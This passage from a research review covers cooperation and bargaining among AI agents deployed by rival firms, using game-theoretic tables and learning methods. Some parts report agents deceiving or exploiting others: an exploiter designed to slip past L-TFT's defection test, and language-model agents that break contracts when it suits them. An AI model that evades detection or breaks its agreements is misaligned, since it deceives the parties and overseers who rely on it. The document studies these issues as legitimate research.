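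Every agent in both groups pursued a shared objective, so sharing alone cannot explain the threefold gap. Xu and colleagues suggest that under a plain sum, an agent receives so much reward from others' harvests that its own actions hardly affect its training signal. They trained for only 300,000 steps and recommended repeating the test with newer algorithms. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) repeated it with algorithms that update the agents one after another. Fairness objectives then produced only minimally more total apples in Clean Up and slightly more in Harvest, a game like Commons Harvest. The much larger gap in the earlier experiment probably came from a training method that works poorly with team reward.

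Free-riding also occurs in teams of language models, where one model can contribute almost nothing but receive equal credit under a shared reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among five recurring failures in training such teams.

### Unequal shares

A high total can still leave some agents with nothing. Xu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises towards 1 as fewer agents hold more of the total. Their team-reward group had an index of nearly 0.8. With seven agents, the index would be 0.71 if two agents split all the apples evenly and 0.86 if one took everything.

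Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found a similar split in a group that produced far more. They trained five agents in Clean Up, each on its own reward plus a weighted average of what the others had recently earned, which is close to team reward. This group ate 1,530 apples, the most of any group they tested. Its richest agent ate a third of them and hardly cleaned. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

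Their own method gives up part of the total for an even split. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses that model to estimate how well the others are doing, without seeing their rewards. It then loses reward for being ahead of the others or behind them. The estimate includes expected future earnings, because otherwise an agent that has just cleaned would look poor even though apples are about to grow for it. Each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the total was about 12% lower. When agents saw only the part of the map around them, this version of the method collapsed because the estimates of future earnings became misleading.

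A single owner has no reason to give up that 12%, since it owns all the apples. Conditional cooperation does not guarantee an even split either, because an amTFT agent enforces whatever division its cooperative policy contains. If team-reward training makes one player the full-time cleaner, amTFT will treat that player's attempts to pick apples as defections.

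## What would separate owners choose to deploy?

A firm that owns every agent can decide how all of them learn. Two rival firms each choose only their own agent, and its earnings depend on what the other firm deploys, so the choice of agent is itself a game. The table gives the payoffs of this game when the agents play ten rounds of the haulage game. The team-reward agent always cooperates, like π^C, and the selfish agent always defects, like π^D. The first number in each cell is the total for the firm choosing the row.

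| | Rival deploys team reward | Rival deploys tit-for-tat | Rival deploys selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| **Selfish agent** | 40, 0 | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

No firm gains by being the only one to share reward. Against a selfish rival, a team-reward agent earns 0, while tit-for-tat earns 9 and a selfish agent earns 10. Against tit-for-tat, a team-reward agent earns 30, the same as tit-for-tat would. Two firms with team-reward agents earn 30 each, but either can raise its total to 40 by switching to a selfish agent. Against tit-for-tat, the same switch lowers a firm's total from 30 to 13, so two tit-for-tat owners have no reason to make it.

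Two selfish agents are also stable, because a firm that switches to tit-for-tat alone earns 9 instead of 10. But it loses only that one point, and if the rival has also chosen tit-for-tat, it earns 17 points more than a selfish agent would. If the rival uses one of these two strategies, tit-for-tat is the better choice when the chance that the rival uses it exceeds 1 in 18.

### Known last rounds and fading vigilance

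The table leaves out an agent that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 31 and its partner earns 27. Once both firms deploy such agents, each can gain by defecting one round earlier, and cooperation unravels, as it does whenever the last round is known.

*CoopEval* (2026), which compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, calls it crucial that players not know which round will be the last. The haulage firms could replace their ten-round contract with one that has a 10% chance of ending after each round. The new contract would still last ten rounds on average, and the expected payoffs in the table would not change. A 10% chance of ending has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, at which defecting against tit-for-tat does not raise a firm's expected payoff.

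Tit-for-tat has another weakness when all the agents cooperate. Tit-for-tat and team-reward agents earn the same with each other, so an owner loses nothing by switching from tit-for-tat to team reward. The owner may gain, since a team-reward agent needs no simulator and never punishes a cooperator by mistake. But team-reward agents rely on tit-for-tat agents to deter selfish ones. If tit-for-tat makes up less than 10/27 (about 37%) of the agents in use and the rest cooperate unconditionally, a new owner who deploys a selfish agent earns more than 30.

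Biologists and economists have found the same slide in simulated populations. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* models 100 players who sometimes make mistakes. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors has a 1.3% chance of spreading to the whole population, slightly better than the 1% expected by chance. Unconditional cooperators can then easily replace tit-for-tat, because mistakes don't draw them into long retaliation, but defectors quickly undermine the unconditional cooperators. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations by García and van Veelen in which a harmless new strategy often made it possible for a harmful one to invade. These indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the shifts between strategies in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

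Players in these models copy successful strategies and change at random, whereas a firm can think ahead and keep a defence that currently earns nothing. It can also check a strategy before deploying it. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models write a complete strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time, so the user can inspect it and test whether it still retaliates.

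### Learning equilibrium

The firms in the table choose between fixed strategies. If their agents learn during the interaction, each firm instead chooses a learning algorithm, a rule that picks the agent's next action based on everything it has seen so far. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) argued that designers should treat this choice as a move in a game against other designers. Earlier research had mostly asked whether a learning rule reaches an equilibrium when every player uses it. That question suits the study of people, who are built alike, but rival designers have no reason to pick the same rule.

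Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, separate the two levels. The base game is the one the agents play, such as Coins. In the learning game, the owners simultaneously submit learning algorithms, and each owner's payoff is its agent's long-run average reward. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game. If both owners submit algorithm A, neither can do better with any alternative A′:

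U(A′, A) ≤ U(A, A)

Here U is the long-run average reward of the owner whose algorithm comes first. Brafman and Tennenholtz require this to hold for every game in a given class, because the agents do not know the payoffs at the start. They call the equilibrium efficient if the agents reach their target payoff, and a deviation stops being beneficial, within a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially in the number of actions and the accuracy required.

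They proved that an efficient learning equilibrium exists for repeated games in which each player sees both players' actions and payoffs, a condition called perfect monitoring. Their algorithm first has the players try every combination of moves, which takes four rounds in the haulage game. The players then work out a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game and play it. If one player deviates from this procedure, the other switches to holding down the deviator's payoff. It can do this before it knows all the payoffs by assuming that any unseen combination would give the deviator nothing, and correcting that assumption as it learns more.

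Agents can be in equilibrium in this sense without cooperating. The only Nash equilibrium of the single-round haulage game is mutual defection, so two agents running this algorithm would explore for four rounds and then earn 1 each. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore defined a second version whose target is the highest joint total. Because that total may be highest when one player does badly, this version lets agents pay each other.

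#### When payoffs are private

The existence proof fails if players cannot see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz's counterexample has two games that look identical to the first player. In game A, the only equilibrium pays the first player 1 and the second player 500. In game B, the only equilibrium pays them 6 and 9. The first player must behave differently in the two games, but can learn which one it is in only from the second player's actions. In game B, the second player can therefore act as if it were in game A, which leads to payoffs of 1 and 10 instead of 6 and 9.

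Two haulage firms with private waiting costs are in a similar position. The result shows that no algorithm can guarantee a learning equilibrium in every game with private payoffs. Some of these games do have one, and Brafman and Tennenholtz found one for games in which both players always receive the same reward.

#### Measuring the temptation to switch

Twenty years later, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, proposed a way to measure how far an algorithm is from equilibrium. Their rationality ratio is the most an owner could earn by switching algorithms while its rival does not, divided by what it earns if neither switches. A ratio of 1 means that an owner cannot gain by switching alone. In the haulage game, a team-reward agent has a ratio of 4/3, because a rival that defects against it earns 4 instead of 3. Permanent defection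 has a ratio of 1, so the ratio measures stability, not welfare.

Bajaj and colleagues applied the ratio to two classic learning rules. In fictitious play, an agent plays its best reply to the mix of moves its partner has made so far. In regret matching, it favours moves that would have earned more in the past. Neither rule's ratio has an upper limit across games, so in some games a rival could multiply its payoff many times over by switching. The researchers then added a phase that responds to any detected departure with punishment for the rest of the game, which brought the ratio down to 1 under mild conditions. This result also requires perfect monitoring, and they showed that without it no algorithm can keep the ratio within a fixed limit in some games.

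### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq and colleagues wanted a learning equilibrium in which agents also cooperate. Their algorithm, Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL), is for repeated symmetric games, in which players who swap strategies also swap their average payoffs. To work out how many games to punish a defector for, an FCL agent has to learn, while it plays, the gain from defecting and the loss per punished game. With two players, it estimates five Q-functions. One gives the value of full cooperation. The other four are two for each player, one giving the most that player could gain by defecting on cooperators and one giving what it could still earn while the other player punishes it.

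The policy with the highest joint total may favour one player, so FCL agents rotate roles from one game to the next. Jacq and colleagues included a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets −3. The players do best jointly by taking turns as the defector, which gives each an average of 3.5. Brafman and Tennenholtz would reach the same total by having one player always defect and compensate the other.

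FCL agents also explore by trying random moves, which other agents could mistake for defection. To prevent this, they all follow the same random schedule, so each agent knows when an unexpected move is exploration.

#### The proof

Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. If everyone runs FCL, no experiment triggers a punishment, and the agents keep trying every action in every state. Q-learning is known to converge under those conditions, so the agents eventually learn the correct values, cooperate, and know how to punish.

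If one player instead runs some other algorithm, but play still reaches every state and action, the FCL agents learn the right values and punish each defection for long enough to cancel its benefit. In the haulage game, a defection followed by one punished game earns the defector an average of 2.5 per game, compared with 3 for cooperating.

The deviator might instead avoid part of the game forever, so that the others never learn about it. The FCL agents can then cooperate and punish within the part that play still reaches, which is also a symmetric game. The best joint outcome there cannot exceed the best in the whole game, so the deviator gains nothing.

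FCL leaves a small incentive to defect because it does not punish defections during exploratory games, when the other player moves at random. In the haulage game, a player that defected in those games would average 2.5, against 2 if it moved at random too. The proof deals with this by keeping exploration rare. If exploration also fades over time, as it did in the experiments, the extra half point has no effect on the long-run average.

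#### What the owners would have to agree on

The theorem's conditions would be hard for two rival firms to meet. Each must see the other's actions and rewards, the game must be symmetric, and both must use the same exploration schedule, which means agreeing on the random numbers used to generate it. The theorem also covers only long-run averages, so it gives no bound on how much an owner could lose while its agent is still learning.

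The experiments support the theorem against simple opponents. Jacq and colleagues paired FCL with a Q-learner and a policy-gradient learner in four matrix games and four small grid games, with 20 runs each. Neither learner scored higher against FCL than another FCL agent did. Adding one punished game to the calculated minimum made FCL noticeably more robust. The experiments did not include an opponent designed to exploit FCL.

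### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché designed an agent, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), that does not need a shared exploration schedule. It observes its partner's actions and tries to infer whether the partner is learning to cooperate. During play, it trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a punishing policy on the negative of the partner's reward. A partner that is learning to cooperate still makes mistakes, so L-TFT cannot treat every departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection.

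L-TFT therefore keeps two models of the partner. One represents a partner that learns from the summed reward as the agent does, with an unknown amount of random exploration, which L-TFT estimates. The other is a flexible network trained only to predict the partner's actions. After each 20-step episode, the agent compares how well the two models predicted the partner's actions. If the cooperative model did nearly as well as the flexible one, L-TFT continues to cooperate.

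To allow for chance, the agent repeats the comparison on many random resamples of its prediction record, a method called bootstrapping. It punishes for one episode if the flexible model predicts better in at least a share *q* of the resamples. Suppose the cooperative model predicts that the partner will cooperate 90% of the time, and the partner does so in 12 of 20 rounds. The flexible model, which learns the true rate of 60%, then predicts better in about 90% of resamples. An agent with *q* = 0.75 would punish, while a more lenient one with *q* = 0.95 would not.

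L-TFT also announces when it is punishing. Its partner does not retaliate against an announced punishment or count it as evidence of defection, which prevents the endless exchanges of retaliation that trouble tit-for-tat. But agents following these rules accept the announcements without checking them, so a partner that announced a punishment in every episode could defect without ever being punished in return. The researchers did not test this.

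#### An exploiter that runs the same test

Clifton and Riché built an exploiter aimed at L-TFT's statistical test. It simulates the test on its own behaviour, defects when it predicts that L-TFT would not detect the defection, and cooperates otherwise. Even when the exploiter had the correct *q*, L-TFT reached full cooperation with it in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter learned to predict punishment whenever it defected. Against an ordinary selfish learner, L-TFT punished effectively but earned little.

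A real rival would not know *q*, so the experiment made *q* part of the owners' choice. One owner picked *q* for its L-TFT agent. The other picked either L-TFT or an exploiter that assumed a particular *q*. Each owner could choose 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95 for *q*. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 4,000 steps, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. The table shows some of the average payoffs per step, with the first owner's listed first.

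| First owner | Rival: L-TFT, *q* = 0.55 | Rival: L-TFT, *q* = 0.95 | Rival: exploiter assuming 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT, *q* = 0.95 | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| L-TFT, *q* = 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |

If both owners chose the lenient agent, each would earn −1.11. That is not stable, because the second owner could earn −0.98 by switching to the exploiter. However, the exploiter would earn only −1.81 if the first owner's agent turned out to be strict.

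In the game's only equilibrium, both owners randomize. The first owner chooses *q* = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and *q* = 0.55 otherwise, and the second chooses a strict L-TFT agent with probability 0.88 and the exploiter otherwise. Their expected payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, respectively, both much closer to the payoff from mutual cooperation than to the payoff from mutual defection.

The exact probabilities deserve little weight because the standard errors are as large as 0.1, and several of the differences that determine the equilibrium are smaller than that. The finding that losses came early is more reliable. In the last ten episodes, every pairing of L-TFT with itself or an exploiter earned within 0.03 of full cooperation. An owner in a long relationship could accept early losses, but one with a short contract might not.

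L-TFT must also know its partner's rewards, and the owners need to agree on what counts as cooperation. Clifton and Riché express this as a choice of welfare function, which they hoped owners would make before deployment.

### Binding the owners instead

Firms that can make agreements before deployment can also agree to share rewards. No firm wants to share alone, but a binding agreement commits the others to sharing too. If the haulage firms adopt the transfer scheme from Willis and colleagues and share enough of their rewards, neither gains by switching to a selfish agent. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each firm still earns 30 over ten rounds.

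The agreement has to bind both firms. Suppose only one firm commits to hand over slightly more than a third of its earnings. The rival's agent does better by cooperating, because it receives a share of the first firm's earnings. The first firm's own agent still does better by defecting, so the first firm earns 4 per round, keeps about 2.67 and passes on 1.33. Both firms earn more than the 1 they get from mutual defection, but their total is 4 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. *CoopEval* cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

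#### Contracts with a fine

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents negotiate the transfers themselves. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between players depending on what happens in the game, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes their rewards. In their prisoner's dilemma, a defector transfers 1.5 units of reward to its partner, which makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does.

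In the haulage game, any fine above 1 has this effect. With a fine of 2, a lone defector and its partner both end up with 2. Each firm's payoffs are then 3, 2, 2 and 1, half the team rewards of 6, 4, 4 and 2. The contract therefore gives each agent the same incentives as team reward, but its owner actually receives these payoffs, so the owner has no reason to retrain the agent on anything else.

Both firms would sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. More generally, Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if players can see everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium achieves the highest joint total. In the proof, the other players reject any contract that gives them less than they would earn without one, so the player proposing the contract can get at most the highest joint total minus those earnings. Some contract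 gives the proposer this amount by making every departure from the best joint plan unprofitable, and the proposer chooses it.

The proposer therefore keeps the entire gain. In the haulage game, it could ask for a signing payment that left it with the equivalent of 5 per round and its rival with 1. If more than one agent can make proposals, the theorem no longer holds, and some equilibria fall short of the best total. Limiting the size of the payments would make the division fairer but might reduce welfare.

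In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts did much better than both selfish training and gifting, in which agents may hand over reward at any step but make no commitment. In Clean Up, one player could offer to give another some of its reward for each piece of waste the other removed. Standard reinforcement learning struggled to find good contracts in harder games, so the researchers first trained agents to play under randomly chosen contracts and only then to propose and accept them. In nearly every version of the three most complex games, these agents earned at least as much in total as a central controller trained on the summed reward. But the researchers designed the possible contracts by hand for each game, and someone would have to do the same for a haulage yard.

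#### Enforcement

An enforcer can apply a fine only if it knows who defected, which requires much the same information as amTFT. Applying a fixed share of earnings requires only reliable accounts, although both firms must value the payments equally. Willis and colleagues list three possible ways to make an agreement binding: legal contracts, smart contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, and programs that inspect each other before they play.

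The experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues could not test enforcement, because the game applied each contract automatically. Language-model agents that negotiate in words can more easily break an agreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that anyone can start and stop such agents, so they may lack the lasting reputation that would make their promises credible. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents broke contracts when it suited them. Prompts that forbade this, or reminded the agents that they would meet again, made violations less common but often substantially reduced the agents' earnings. The paper concludes that contracts between agents will need to be backed by real institutional incentives, because otherwise an owner may also profit from its agent's breach and encourage it.

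## When owners disagree about what counts as cooperation

A contract or a threat of punishment can enforce cooperation only once the owners have agreed on what counts as cooperation. amTFT, CCC and team reward normally use the sum of the players' payoffs as the target. In the haulage game, neither firm has reason to object to this target. Mutual cooperation gives each firm 3, which produces the highest total, and no other outcome gives the worse-off firm more than 3.

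The choice is easy there because the game is symmetric, so if the firms can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). If one firm prefers (3, 2) and the other prefers (2, 3), they can choose between the two by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each firm 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that this solution is acceptable under every impartial welfare function, one that ignores which player is which. Firms with different trucks, customers and costs have no such easy compromise.

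### Bargaining problems

Suppose the two haulage firms share a hired crane and get nothing from it unless both book the same session. The morning session is worth 4 to the first firm and 1 to the second, and the evening session is worth 2 to each. These are the payoffs of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the game Stastny and colleagues used. It is named after a story about two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

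Both sessions are Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal, meaning no change can raise one firm's payoff without lowering the other's. A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the owners have conflicting preferences. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives the older definition from economics, in which a bargaining problem consists of a set of payoffs the players could agree on and a disagreement point, the payoffs they receive if they fail to agree. In the crane game, the disagreement point is (0, 0).

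The crane game isn't a social dilemma, because neither firm gains by abandoning a session they have both booked. The firms only have to choose one, and different welfare functions choose differently:

| Welfare function | Morning (4, 1) | Evening (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lowest payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash product | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

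The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point. If the firms book the morning with probability *p*, the product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2, a fair coin. Another standard rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. It also results in a fair coin, which gives the first firm a gain of 3 out of a possible 4 and the second 1.5 out of 2.

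Welfare functions can rule out some demands. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher. But in the crane game, each firm can defend its preferred session with a reasonable principle. If the owners train their agents separately on different welfare functions, the agents fail to coordinate when they meet. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

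### How sincere cooperators end up in conflict

The researchers generalised amTFT so that its cooperative policy can maximise any welfare function *w*, and called the result amTFT(*w*). Suppose the first firm's agent maximises the sum of the payoffs and the second firm's agent maximises the lowest payoff. The first agent books the morning, the second agent books the evening, and both earn 0.

Neither agent counts this as defection, because amTFT counts only a partner's gains, and here the partner loses. The second firm would have earned 1 by booking the morning, so its debit is 0 − 1 = −1. The second firm's agent calculates the first firm's debit as 0 − 2 = −2. Both agents therefore go on cooperating, each in its own way, and earn 0 in every round. A CCC agent, which uses only its own reward, would treat the same zeros as a sign of defection.

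Open punishment appears when an agent can gain by following its own idea of fairness. The researchers built an asymmetric version of Coins with two coins on the board. Both players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more. The player whose colour matches a Disagreement coin can collect it alone. Total reward is highest if both players always go for the Cooperation coin, but a welfare function that penalises inequality lets the less favoured player occasionally take a Disagreement coin. An amTFT(*w*) agent trained on the sum of rewards treats this as defection and punishes it by waiting, so that neither player can collect the Cooperation coin.

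In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) shows that conditional cooperators can clash even when they agree about how to treat each other's cooperation. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or takes them all, and then the players swap roles. Each player submits a written strategy, and a language model reads both to decide what the dictator does. Two of the strategies share with reciprocators and take from defectors, but they differ over players who share with everyone. One takes from such players because their generosity benefits defectors, while the other takes from anyone who would exploit them. When the two strategies meet, each takes from the other.

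In Glass's scoring, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before, fighting over the norms reduces the pair's total from 13.7 to 8.2. In the simulation, welfare differed by only 0.3% between populations that settled on one norm and those that settled on the other, so the fight affects welfare far more than the choice of norm does.

### Results with amTFT(*w*) and LOLA

Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0, for complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions, or ideas of fairness, in use. Agents from separate training runs had these average scores in the asymmetric Coins game, with agents that accept either welfare function in the last row and column.

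| First agent's welfare function | Partner: sum | Partner: inequality-averse | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same welfare function did well together, even though they had trained separately. Agents with different functions clashed severely in one pairing (0.12) but not when the functions were swapped (0.92), likely because the Cooperation coin favours the first player. When the first player follows the sum, it punishes its partner for taking Disagreement coins. When the functions are swapped, the first player is willing to give up coins that its partner never tries to take, so neither has anything to punish.

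LOLA agents, which learn by anticipating their partner's learning, have no welfare function for the owner to set. Agents from separate runs cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but often failed to coordinate in the repeated crane game. In the crane game, each pair that trained together settled on a good outcome, but different pairs settled on different ones. An owner who never considers fairness can therefore still deploy an agent that follows a fixed standard of fairness.

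The LOLA results in the asymmetric Coins game are less informative about normative disagreement. Most runs converged on roughly equal payoffs, and the runs that the researchers labelled as favouring the sum of payoffs differed only slightly from the rest.

Even after owners choose a welfare function, their agents may not learn it. Some amTFT(*w*) agents trained on the sum in the crane game learned the evening session instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. A firm could likewise discard its own failed runs, but it couldn't check its rival's agents.

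### Norm-adaptive policies

As a remedy, the researchers propose an agent that can follow more than one norm. They define a norm as a set of acceptable policies, a rule for detecting departures from them, and a punishment. A norm-adaptive policy can switch between norms depending on what has happened so far.

An amTFT(𝒲) agent starts with one welfare function from a set 𝒲 of acceptable ones. If the partner departs from the expected policy, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent picks again at random from 𝒲. It punishes only if it detects an actual defection.

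In the crane game, suppose both agents accept either of two functions, the sum of the payoffs or the lowest payoff, and detect a clash after one round. If they start with different functions and both pick again, they match with probability 1/2, so the clash lasts two rounds on average. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the agents had no acceptable function in common.

In the asymmetric Coins game, making the partner adaptive raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making both agents adaptive raised it to 0.91. Adaptation helped little where there was no clash. The pairing that already scored 0.92 fell to 0.85 when its first agent became adaptive, although that small difference may be due to chance.

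The method recovers most of the loss, but its designers had to list the welfare functions in advance. Two firms could agree to maximize the sum of their payoffs and still disagree about how to forecast demand, and no choice of welfare function would settle that disagreement. Stastny and colleagues also assume that both agents have the same correct model of the game.

### The cost of being flexible

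An adaptive agent gives way to a stubborn one. If the first firm's agent accepts either session and the second firm's accepts only the evening, they end up booking the evening, and the first firm earns 2 instead of the 4 it would get in the morning. Each owner therefore has to decide whether its agent should insist on its preferred session. The table gives the average payoffs per round, ignoring the first few rounds and assuming that two flexible agents settle on each session half the time.

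| | Second firm insists on evening | Second firm accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm insists on morning** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First firm accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each firm earns more by insisting if its rival is flexible, and by being flexible if its rival insists. The owners' choice of agent is therefore another bargaining problem, with two equilibria in which exactly one firm insists. In a third equilibrium, each firm insists with probability 1/3, so both insist one time in nine. The firms average 2.67 and 1.33 in this equilibrium, less than two flexible agents would earn.

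Stastny and colleagues use the same logic to show that no agent can both cooperate fully with every reasonable norm and be safe from exploitation. Suppose each firm deploys an agent that follows the firm's own preferred equilibrium. The first firm's agent faces a partner following the evening equilibrium, and its best reply to that partner earns 2, so it can't average more than 2. For the same reason, the second firm's agent can't average more than 1. An agent could let a partner earn more than this by insisting on its preferred equilibrium, but that would give the partner's owner a reason to insist.

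With permanent punishments, the agents may not even reach this limit. The first firm's harshest punishment is to always book the morning, and the second firm's is to always book the evening. These are the bookings that caused the clash, so the agents earn 0 forever.

If agents can read each other's code, renegotiation can secure each of them a minimum payoff. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that look for an outcome better for both when their demands clash. Under its assumptions, each player can secure at least its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome, but cannot in general guarantee more. In the crane game, these minimums are 2 and 1, which is better than 0 and 0. However, separate firms may be reluctant to show each other their agents' code.

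### Scaling and weighting in a shared reward

Owners who agree to train on a team reward still have to decide how to combine their payoffs. In the crane game, suppose the first firm changes its unit of measurement so that its payoffs of 4 and 2 become 1.6 and 0.8. The outcomes at the yard are the same, but the rankings by total and by minimum payoff both reverse. The evening now has the higher total, 2.8 to 2.6, and the morning has the higher minimum, 1 to 0.8.

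Weighting a firm's payoffs in the training signal has the same effect as changing their unit. The sum favours the morning only if the first firm's payoffs have more than half the weight of the second's, so negotiating over the weights is the same as negotiating over the session. Measuring payoffs as profits in pounds can settle the units, but a firm that also cares about late deliveries or tired drivers has no obvious way to convert those concerns into pounds.

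The Nash product avoids this problem because a change of unit multiplies all its values by the same number. The sum of logarithms that Xu and colleagues used ranks outcomes the same way. Clifton and Riché point out that maximising the Nash product may need new learning methods, because the product of two long-run totals doesn't break down into step-by-step rewards. Standard Q-learning can maximise a sum because the two rewards at each step add up to a single reward.

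*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can favour one side disproportionately if a player's payoffs have passed through a nonlinear function, such as a neural network's estimate of its preferences. The paper instead has a mediator ask each agent only which direction of change it most prefers.

Comparing raw payoffs can even reward defection. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner's sentences are all five years longer because of an earlier conviction. The table gives sentences as negative payoffs, with the first prisoner's listed first.

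| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

When both prisoners cooperate, their payoffs differ by 5. If the second prisoner defects, the gap shrinks to 2, so a training signal that penalises inequality pushes that prisoner towards defection. Demir and colleagues instead measure each prisoner's payoff on a scale from that prisoner's worst outcome to their best. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both, so there is no gap to penalise.

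They also tested the apple-picking game Harvest, with half the agents earning three times as much per apple as the others. Under a standard inequality penalty, the low earners stopped moving. Under a related method that steers agents towards equal rewards, the low earners targeted the high earners with their beams, which narrowed the gap. Rescaling removed these effects and raised rewards. The version they tested also let the designer set how much weight each agent gives to fairness, and owners would again have to negotiate these weights.

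### What stops an owner from misreporting

If the agents train on the sum of the firms' reported payoffs, the second firm can report that the evening is worth 6 instead of 2. The sum then favours the evening by 8 to 5. The second firm gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first firm could respond by exaggerating too, and the training signal would soon have little to do with either firm's interests.

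Economists usually deal with this by making a firm pay when its report changes the decision, an approach that goes back to Theodore Groves's work in 1973. The firm pays the amount the other firm loses from the change. The second firm would have to pay 2 for an evening session that gains it only 1, so it no longer gains by lying. With honest reports, the first firm gets the morning session and pays 1. The payment has to go to a third party, because otherwise the second firm could raise its income by exaggerating its loss.

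*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that collecting money after every report is often infeasible. Its method instead keeps each agent uncertain about how its report will affect the outcome, so the agent can't tell whether to overstate or understate.

Owners can also manipulate the training itself. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) studies agents that alter the updates they send while jointly training a model, and uses a payment scheme to keep their possible gain below a set limit. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) has a similar result for agents that misstate their costs. Both guarantees are for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, so they don't cover training neural networks to play Coins, which is not convex.

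Doing without reports doesn't solve the crane problem either. Reciprocal Q-augmentation swaps roles to estimate the partner's payoff. With this method, the first firm's agent would value the morning at 4 + 4 = 8 and the evening at 4, while the second firm's agent would value the morning at 2 and the evening at 4. Each agent would maximise its own estimate of the total, so they would book different sessions.

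### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models from different companies often do better than Stastny and colleagues' agents, perhaps because they can talk. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) measured the share of the best possible joint result that pairs of models achieved in negotiation. When their goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8% together, while Claude reached 63.7% with a copy of itself and GPT-5 Mini reached 68.2% with a copy of itself. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as their goals became more compatible.

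Agents can reach a deal and still split the gains unevenly. In the supply-chain bargaining simulations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the gains as a buyer facing models from other companies, while Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% as a seller. GPT-5.2 got 37.9% as a buyer facing its own copy but 54.7% facing other companies' models, so an owner can't predict its likely share from tests against copies.

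Language models also have their own leanings on fairness. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gave one of two negotiating models an ethical framework but not the other. The outcomes suggested that the second model tended to favour the worst off. Such a model might resist a partner that maximises the combined reward, even if its owner never chose a position on fairness. But models can also be too accommodating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while agents built to maximise their expected gain often rejected them.

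Training for individual gain can make models less accommodating. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by bargaining with itself closed fewer deals when one or both sides lacked information. In most of these cases, the total value of the deals also fell.

### Which approach suffers more

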